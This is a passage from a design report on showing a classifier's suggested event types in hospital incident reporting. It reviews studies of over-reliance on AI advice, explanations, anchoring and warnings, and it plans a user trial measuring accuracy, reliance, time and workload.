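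Explaining two answers when the AI was unsure made people agree with it less often but did not improve their final accuracy. A person who doubts the first option still has to find the right one. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage may also have left little for an explanation to add, since seven of the AI's eight wrong answers on each set of reviews were among the 25 with the lowest confidence. Users still liked the adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the percentage. Users could therefore rate an explanation highly in a satisfaction survey even if it does not improve their accuracy.

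Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such results occur because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. Reading an explanation of a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so many people do neither carefully. The researchers tested this in five studies, with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when right answers paid more.

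Coloured words can lead an analyst straight to the relevant sentence in an incident report, but they save little checking effort for the reporter who wrote it. Reporters often don't know the event types well, so a one-line definition beside each option probably saves them more effort.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared highlights with written reasoning directly. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise of a pupil was effective. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, four of which were wrong in each set of 20. Averaged over both groups, the results were:

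| What people saw | Right overall | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 70.5% | 52.6% |
| Suggestion only | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Suggestion and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Suggestion and written reasoning | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Suggestion and both | 74.9% | 77.9% |

Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, but highlighting did not. Neither significantly affected overall accuracy, and in every condition people were less accurate than GPT-4, which scored 80%. People took about 6 to 7 seconds per judgement with the suggestion alone and 10 to 13 with an explanation. Most of the increase in over-reliance came from the suggestion, and changing the explanation cannot remove that part.

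*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 4,302 lay people decided whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance and helped them correct a mistaken first impression even when the AI was also wrong. Correcting a mistake is easier with two categories, because rejecting the wrong one leaves only the right one. With 25 event types, a reporter who rejects a wrong option still has 24 to choose from. Explanations also helped more when the AI was confident, whereas a second option matters most when the classifier is unsure.

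Highlighting can also raise trust without giving people useful information. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites an earlier experiment in which highlighted words made people trust a program's predictions more, even when the words were chosen at random.

### Written rationales

A language model can write a sentence or two in support of each option. The clearest evidence on what this does comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In their first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether the skin mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's unaided answers:

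| Shown with the AI's prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the photograph | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with confidence alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they improve accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The 2024 classifier's first option would be right for only about 55% of all the maternity reports. If reporters reacted like these participants, written explanations would lower their accuracy slightly. Judging skin photographs is only distantly comparable to categorizing incident reports, but a hospital can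 do the same calculation with figures from its own trial.

Lay people were especially inclined to trust written explanations over heat maps or similar photographs when the explanations were poor. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

Doctors were less easily misled than the lay group. In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians identified skin diseases from photographs, a much harder task, and benefited from the AI whether or not its prediction was right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports gains of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nurses who file reports are experts on patient care but often not on event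 types, so they may resemble the lay group more than the physicians when choosing a category.

Step-by-step reasoning did help specialists in another trial. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help. Those who saw its five likeliest diagnoses, each with a short justification, were only 2.5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

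The list of five is closer to the incident-report interface, so its weak result is some evidence against showing a rationale with each option. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was right for only 65% of cases in that format, compared with 80% with step-by-step reasoning, so part of the gap between the two groups probably comes from the quality of the advice. A fair test would keep the suggestions the same and change only the explanations.

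A persuasive rationale may not reflect how the classifier reached its prediction. In the skin experiments, GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, explained predictions made by a different model. It rarely invented features of the photograph, but it interpreted ambiguous ones to fit the prediction. When the other model classified one harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. An interface that adds a language model's rationale to a support vector machine's prediction has the same problem, because the language model has no access to the decision boundary that produced the prediction. A model that classifies the report and then explains its choice may also make up a plausible reason. Reasoning written before the answer can influence the answer, but it may still leave out what mattered most.

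A team can test a rationale by deleting the words it cites and running the classifier again. Suppose the rationale for the five-word report is "medication related, because the pump stopped delivering the drug". Deleting "pump" and "stopped" lowers the probability of "medication related" only from 46% to 36%, and that category still ranks first by a wide margin, so the rationale cited the wrong words. A rationale that cites "pitocin" passes, because deleting that word puts "equipment or devices" first. Passing does not prove that a rationale is faithful, but a team that finds many failures should not present the rationales as the classifier's reasons.

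Rationales may also draw attention away from better information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 lay people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, along with the documents behind them. Participants named the documents as the most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. Any rationale shown beside an option should quote the narrative word for word, and the program can check that the quoted words appear there.

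### Evidence for and against each option

All the explanations so far justify an answer the AI has already given. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which a person considers several possible answers and the program gives evidence for and against each without recommending one. For the pump report, the screen might show "pitocin" as evidence for "medication related" and "stopped" as evidence against it, and also list the evidence for and against "equipment or devices".

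One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how common a word is in one event type and in all the others:

weight of evidence = log(share of this type's reports with the word ÷ share of other reports with the word)

If "pump" appears in 40% of equipment reports and 5% of all others, its weight for "equipment or devices" is log(40 ÷ 5), or +2.08. If it appears in 4% of medication reports and 9% of all others, its weight for "medication related" is −0.81, so the word counts against that type. Unlike LIME, this simple version describes the archive rather than a contextual classifier's behaviour, so its evidence can disagree with the classifier's ranking.

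Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested evidence of this kind with 302 lay people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
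| Evidence for and against every price level | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Evidence on every price level greatly reduced over-reliance but somewhat increased under-reliance, and it took no longer to use. Participants in the middle group often ignored the evidence because they could not tell which price level it supported. A reporter who sees green words beside two options in the 2024 design may have the same difficulty.

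The model in the experiment was often wrong, which favoured displays that reduce over-reliance. Showing the evidence instead of the recommendation raises accuracy by at most 20.6 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 6.6 points when the model is right. Showing the recommendation therefore gives better accuracy once the model is right more than about 76% of the time. That threshold may be even lower, because some people who rejected a wrong price level will have picked another wrong one. The 2024 classifier is close to the threshold, with 75.4% accuracy on its seven event types.

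Evidence can also mislead by itself. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and every participant who saw it chose medium, but the right answer was high. A report about a broken pump could mislead in the same way if a drug's name dominates the account.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence, as Miller proposes, takes more mental effort than accepting a recommendation, and that it suits important decisions made by experts with time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made in large numbers. Most incident reports involve decisions of this kind, so showing evidence for and against each category makes more sense for analysts reviewing unclear or serious reports than for a nurse at the end of a shift.

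### Evidence without a verdict

A simpler display gives people relevant material without a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Each group of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The researchers analysed the 280 sentences on which the second AI was least confident, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

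Showing people only search results and selected quotations was the one form of help that significantly improved their accuracy. When the helper's hidden verdict was right, people with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the helper's reasoning and verdict did even better when the helper was right (86%), but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

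Another group saw two complete arguments, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This is the closest equivalent to giving a persuasive rationale for each of two event types. The arguments caused no over-reliance, but they brought no benefit, even when the helper was right. Opposing rationales may cancel each other out. In the two-answer experiment by Xu and colleagues, however, each answer also came with an explanation, and people benefited when the model was right.

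In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task with practice, and the quotations no longer helped. The full output with a verdict and confidence score now made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. Analysts classify reports every day and may outgrow an explanation in the same way, so a result from the first month may not hold a year later. Most reporters file too few reports to get that much practice, so the two groups may need different displays.

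An incident report's narrative already contains most of the evidence about the event. The program can add the hospital's definitions and a few similarly worded past reports whose event types analysts have settled. These examples should come from both options. In the skin experiment, the similar photographs all carried the predicted label, and when the AI was wrong, people who saw them lost more accuracy than people who saw only the AI's confidence. The hospital also has to remove details that identify patients or staff before showing past reports to a reporter.

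### Fitting the explanation to the user

The best-supported display for reporters shows each option with its calibrated percentage and a one-line definition. For the pump report, the definitions might be "wrong drug, dose, time or patient" and "a device failed, was missing or was hard to use". A nurse who knows that the drug and dose were correct can choose the second option without studying any highlighted words. Each category's definition is the same on every report, so it can't make a weak prediction seem stronger than it is.

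Analysts have more use for coloured words. The interface should give each word the colour of the option it supports more, and leave it uncoloured if it supports both about equally. When the two options are close, the interface can also show similar past reports of each type below the definitions.

Hospitals should not show written rationales until a trial has measured their effect separately for right and wrong options. A hospital that wants to try them would be safest starting with cases where the classifier is confident and usually right, although people need the least help with those cases.

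## Reducing over-reliance on the suggestions

A reporter in a hurry may click the first option without reading the definitions or calibrated percentages, which then don't help. Designers can make this less likely by changing when the options appear, how they are arranged and what the reporter does before choosing. Most of these measures take time or make people reject more good suggestions.

### How over-reliance arises

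Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reporter who sees "medication related" before thinking about event types will probably ask only whether that category fits the incident with the pump. The category fits well enough, because the pump was delivering a drug.

People also follow suggestions to save effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom analyse each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI. After five correct suggestions, someone at the end of a shift might reasonably accept the top category without checking it, but this fails if the sixth suggestion is wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more often when its advice is harder to verify.

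Finally, people may stop looking once one of the two options seems acceptable, even if a better event type is on the full list.

All three habits can lead to the same wrong choice, but they call for different measures. Hiding the suggestions until the reporter has answered prevents anchoring on them, but it doesn't help someone who is short of time, and it may make matters worse.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

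*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that come from automation bias. One is the commission error, in which someone relies too much on advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a reporter might write that the pump stopped but still file the report under the suggested category, "medication related".

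An omission error occurs when someone fails to act because the tool did not prompt them to. Suppose a report describes a blood sample that reached the laboratory without a label, and its last line mentions that a doctor meanwhile prescribed a dose based on an old result. The classifier gives "laboratory test" 94%, the analyst confirms it and closes the report, and nobody looks into the dose. The event type is right, so measuring the classifier's or the analyst's accuracy would not reveal the error.

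Warning analysts that suggestions may be wrong would not have helped, because this suggestion was right. A short question such as "Does the report describe a second problem?" might help, but analysts would have to answer it for every report.

### Evidence from professionals

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead even physicians who have learned to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult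 the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). No group worked without advice, so part of this difference may come from help the second group did not receive rather than from harm caused by the errors. The flawed advice had errors in half the cases, which is close to the 2024 classifier's error rate, since its first option would be wrong for about 45% of all the maternity reports.

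Professionals can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and the researchers had made it wrong for five of the 24 lesions. With the AI, average accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong.

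The dermatologists under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 82 judgements, but kept a wrong answer in 1,245 judgements where the AI was right. The second figure somewhat overstates how often they disregarded the AI, because they answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant) and the researchers counted answers near the middle as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion was still marked wrong, despite having moved towards the AI's answer.

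*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was unreliable after seeing enough outcomes. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, half of whom the AI had labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

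The 105 physicians in the first experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Because of this difference, each physician saw about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients with the less favourable label. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment the drug did not work, and physicians again trusted the labels and failed to notice.

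Vinas and colleagues suggest that the physicians' own choices distorted what they saw, because they treated fewer "low sensitivity" patients and so saw fewer recoveries among them. Something similar could happen to an analyst who trusts the classifier on "laboratory test" and rereads only the reports filed under "other". The analyst would rarely see a misfiled laboratory report and might conclude that there are few. However, an analyst always has the narrative, whereas the physicians at first had only the label.

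Evidence from real practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial that compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's text. But the comparison doesn't show what the physicians did when the assessment was wrong. They could also question the patient, which an analyst usually cannot do.

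### Whether experience protects

Experience partly protects against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

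| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy. The more experienced dermatologists relied slightly less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they gained no more from it than the less experienced ones. Accuracy rose by about one point both for dermatologists with up to five years of experience and for those with more.

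Analysts usually have more experience with event types than reporters do, since a nurse with 20 years on the ward may have filed only a few dozen reports.

### Asking for the user's answer first

The most direct way to prevent anchoring is to ask people for their own answer before showing them any options. The dermatologists worked this way, as did the 108 lay people in an experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*. Each lay person answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer.

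| | Dermatologists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 200 of 481 (42%) |
| Right answers lost when the AI was wrong | 82 of 569 (14%) | 94 of 203 (46%) |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 64.9% | 67.5% |

Even after answering first, the lay people gave up nearly half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. The dermatologists kept most of theirs but learned little from the AI. Both groups gained at most a few points in accuracy and finished 10 to 14 points below the AI.

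These rates can be used to estimate roughly how a suggestion would affect reporters' choice of event type. Suppose that unaided reporters are right for 80 reports in 100, the classifier's first option is right for 75, and they make mistakes independently. If reporters answered first and then saw only that option, they would get about 1.4 fewer reports right per 100 at the dermatologists' rates and 3.0 fewer at the lay people's rates. Accuracy would fall in both cases because these reporters are right more often than the classifier.

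Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first, using 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. The physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they answered first and 75% without the AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered first took 723 seconds per case and those who saw the AI's analysis first took 631.

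The AI alone scored close to 90% in this trial, so the advice physicians anchored on was usually good. Asking people for their own answers first makes more sense when those answers are at least as accurate as the classifier's. To tell which case applies, a hospital needs to know how accurate its staff are without the classifier.

Language models can also anchor on the user's answer, so a reporter may mistake a repetition of their own answer for independent confirmation. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. The interface should therefore classify the narrative before the reporter answers and keep the result hidden until then, or at least leave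 the reporter's answer out of the model's input.

### On request or after a delay

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they follow an AI. One asked for their own answer first, another showed the suggestion only when they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

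| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | The three slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from roughly 72% to 67%. People using the slower designs still did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the most laborious one.

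Participants found the slower designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the interface more also did worse when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a design by satisfaction survey. The slower designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got the whole task right 11% of the time with these designs, up from 2%. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

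Other attempts to make people think harder have had mixed results. Chen, Luo and Sra had an AI ask some participants questions that prompted them to reflect on its suggestions, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles language models play in decisions, notes that such measures can even increase automation bias, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

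The mock-up by Chen and colleagues already works partly on request, because the options appear only after the reporter presses "classify". Reporters have a real choice only if the event type menu also works without the button. A nurse who knows that the event was a fall can then select "fall" without seeing the suggestions. An artificial delay is harder to justify in a reporting form, because thirty seconds is a long time to look at a message and a busy nurse may use the time for something else.

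### Where the suggestions appear and in what order

People give more weight to AI text when they read it before the original material. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people descriptions of four products, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, in either order. Whichever came first anchored people's opinions. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

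The experiment measured opinions of products such as dog leashes and bin bags, which have no right answer, so it doesn't show that reading the summary first made anyone less accurate. Still, the change it suggests for analysts is easy to make. Their screen should show the narrative at the top and the options below, preferably out of sight until they scroll down. The order matters less for reporters, who already know the story before they see any options.

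People may favour the first option in a list because of its position, as Xu and colleagues suspected in their experiment with two answers. Shuffling the options would remove any systematic advantage, but reporters who always click the top option would make many more errors. With the 2024 classifier, they would be right for only about 42% of the test reports, compared with 75% in the ranked order, because the top option would be the classifier's second choice half the time.

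Shuffling the two options reduces accuracy less when their probabilities are nearly equal. For the confused handover, with options at 34% and 27%, someone who always clicks the top option would be right 34% of the time if the options were ranked and 30.5% of the time if their order were random. A hospital could shuffle such close pairs, but an order that changes from report to report may confuse people. It could instead show the options side by side, at the same size, with their percentages.

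### Warning people about errors

A warning works better if it mentions errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify fictitious tissue samples by colour with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about some of them. One group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those who read the accuracy rate, although the two figures give the same information.

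People who work with a biased AI tend to keep making its typical mistake after they stop using it, but students who had read the warning about its errors did so less. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also reduced this effect. If a classifier keeps filing omissions under "care coordination or communication", reporters may likewise learn to do so.

A warning only partly solves the problem. In a third experiment, people with the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI. The effect of the wording is also uncertain, since an earlier study by Kim and Song, cited by Vicente and Matute, found no difference between "20% error rate" and "80% accuracy". But the warning takes little time to read, so the interface may as well say "the first option is wrong for about 1 report in 4" instead of "right for 3 in 4". The figure should come from the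 hospital's own recent reports. Frequent reporters will probably stop noticing the warning if it never changes.

### Leaving nothing preselected

If the form arrives with an event type filled in, reporters can accept it with no effort but need several clicks to change it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested a similar setup with 410 people who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some worked without help, some saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, and others saw those labels already highlighted on the form. People accepted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Many of the excerpts had several defensible labels, so not every change was an error.

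People took longer with suggestions, averaging 78 seconds per excerpt with suggestions as text and 66 with highlighted labels, compared with 54 without help. This may be because they also had to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions still felt more confident in their answers.

Leaving the event type field empty adds one click for the reporter, and the 2024 design already does this. The exception is a hospital that lets an accurate classifier fill in the field when its confidence is high. That hospital should record that the classifier chose the event type. If it asks the reporter to confirm the choice instead, the record will suggest that somebody checked it, when the reporter may only have clicked "next".

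### Showing or hiding the percentages

Hiding the percentages removes users' clue about when to be careful, even though it might seem to make them judge each option on its merits. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such a clue in a randomised trial. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families.

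Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. In the meal experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra, people also became significantly more accurate when they could see the AI's confidence beside their own, although that group had only 18 people.

The interface should therefore show percentages only if the team has checked them against labelled reports, because inflated percentages would encourage over-reliance. A hospital whose language model does not give reliable percentages could copy the traffic light by running a second model from another company and showing amber when the two disagree. This adds to the cost of each report, and the two models may still make the same mistake.

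### A nurse with a few minutes

The main argument against adding steps for reporters is that they may discourage reporting. In a hypothetical example, a forcing step raises the share of reports with the right event type from 80% to 85%, but 5 reporters in 100 give up before submitting. The hospital then has about 81 correctly filed reports instead of 80, and never hears about five of the events. That is a bad trade, because an analyst can correct a wrong event type later but can't recover a missing report. None of the experiments above measured how many people would abandon a voluntary form, so a hospital should count abandoned forms before and after it adds any step.

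Second, suspicion of the classifier also reduces accuracy, as it did when the dermatologists missed 1,245 corrections. A reporter who has to justify every accepted suggestion may start to reject good ones.

The lighter measures suit a nurse best. The event type field starts empty, the full menu works without the classifier, and the suggested options appear only when the nurse presses the button. The options are shown with checked percentages, one line about how often they are wrong, and a "none of these" choice. A nurse who still cannot decide should be able to submit the report and leave the event type to the analyst. This creates some work for the analyst, but less than a guess that looks like a considered answer.

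A better classifier would allow a light version of answering first. The nurse picks an event type from the menu, and the options appear only if that choice is not among the classifier's two likeliest. Nurses who agree with the classifier then lose no time. Whether this helps depends on how often the two options include the right event type. The figures below are for 100 reports, of which unaided nurses get 80 right, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's:

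| Right type among the first two | Right answers interrupted | Wrong answers for which the right type appears |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (2024 classifier, all event types) | 30 | at most 12 |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 4 | at most 19 |

With the 2024 classifier, most interruptions would come when the nurse was already right. If nurses gave up 14% of these right answers and corrected 10% of the wrong ones, as the dermatologists did, they would lose about four right answers and gain one. With the better classifier, they would lose fewer than one and gain about two.

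### An analyst with a queue

Analysts review many reports in a row, so they are more likely than reporters to develop a habit of accepting suggestions. They are also paid to review reports and can't abandon the form, so a more demanding design is reasonable. The interface would first show only the narrative. After the analyst chooses an event type, it would reveal the classifier's suggestions and the reporter's choice. This would also make analysts less likely to repeat a reporter's mistake.

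Working without the suggestions takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in short texts and took about 50% longer when they could not see a language model's labels. The agreement between them fell only slightly, and the researchers went back to showing the labels. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the figure gives a rough idea of the extra time. If an analyst needs two minutes per report with suggestions and three without, the 34 reports that reach the large Canadian health system each day would take 34 minutes longer.

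Analysts could limit this to reports that may be severe, reports with two close options, and a random sample of the rest. If these made up a third of all reports, this would add about 11 minutes a day. For the other reports, analysts can see the options below the narrative straight away. The random sample is important because a classifier can be confident but wrong about reports that look easy.

When the analyst and the classifier disagree, it may be better for someone else to decide. The dermatologists adopted the AI's right answer in only 10% of the cases they had got wrong, and analysts who have just chosen an answer may be equally reluctant to change it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts by what they reveal about the speaker, used a better arrangement. Annotators made their own judgements before seeing the language model's, and an expert later reviewed texts on which they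 disagreed. In several cases, the model had found a label that the annotators had overlooked.

When an analyst disagrees with the classifier, a hospital with two analysts can send the report to the other analyst, who has not yet seen it. The second analyst should see both event types with their definitions, but not which one came from the classifier. This also catches some omission errors, since the classifier may have based its suggestion on a sentence about a wrong dose that the first analyst skipped.

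## Testing the interface with users

None of the experiments on suggestions described so far used incident reports, so a hospital has to run a trial to find out whether its staff choose event types better with the two-option interface.

### The displays to compare

The trial needs four displays:

- the full list of event types, with no suggestion
- the full list and the classifier's first option
- the full list and its first two options
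- the full list and its first two options, with explanations

Every option comes with its checked percentage. The fifth comparison is the classifier alone, which needs no participants because the team only has to count how often its first option is right on the same reports.

The test needs a one-option display for comparison because a two-option display also contains the first option. If accuracy rises from 72% with no suggestion to 78% with two options, the first option may account for the whole gain.

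If a team only compares people with and without the classifier, it can see an improvement and miss that the classifier alone would have done better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). For choices from a fixed set of answers, such as event types, the shortfall was 0.27.

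When people were more accurate than the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.54. One of the pooled experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. A team that only compared people with and without the AI would have reported a 14-point improvement on the hotel reviews, although the AI alone was more accurate.

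The same researchers updated this work in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read the experiments and covered 420 papers on generative AI. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, so most could not have shown whether the combination did worse than the AI. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The update also left out simple classifiers, so its results apply more to an interface built on a language model than to one built on a support vector machine.

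In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

### Real users and settled labels

Most experiments on reliance use people who would never do the task at work. Of the 22 reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 recruited lay people. A hospital can test the interface with its own incident reporters and safety analysts, but the two groups need different trials.

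Analysts can work on past reports, since reading other people's narratives is their job. These reports need event types that other analysts have already settled, with two labelling each report independently. Few hospitals have enough analysts to fill four groups, so each analyst should use all four displays, with different reports for each display and in an order that varies between analysts.

A live trial tests reporters better than past reports do, because reporters normally know more about their own incident than the narrative contains. The form assigns each reporter to one display for the whole trial, and two analysts later label each report independently, without knowing which display the reporter saw. If a narrative is too vague to label, the analysts should ask the reporter what happened before choosing an event type. Otherwise the team may count reporters as wrong for using knowledge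 they left out of the narrative. The team should also count abandoned forms under each display.

### What to measure

The team sorts the reports by whether the classifier's first option, its second option or neither is right. It can then calculate seven measures for each display:

- accuracy = right choices ÷ all reports
- over-reliance = wrong options accepted ÷ reports whose first option is wrong
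- under-reliance = right first options rejected ÷ reports whose first option is right
- correct choice of the second option = right second options chosen ÷ reports whose second option is right
- correct answers outside both options = right event types chosen from the full list ÷ reports for which neither option is right
- time = median number of seconds from the appearance of the event type screen to the final choice
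- workload = sum of six ratings ÷ 6

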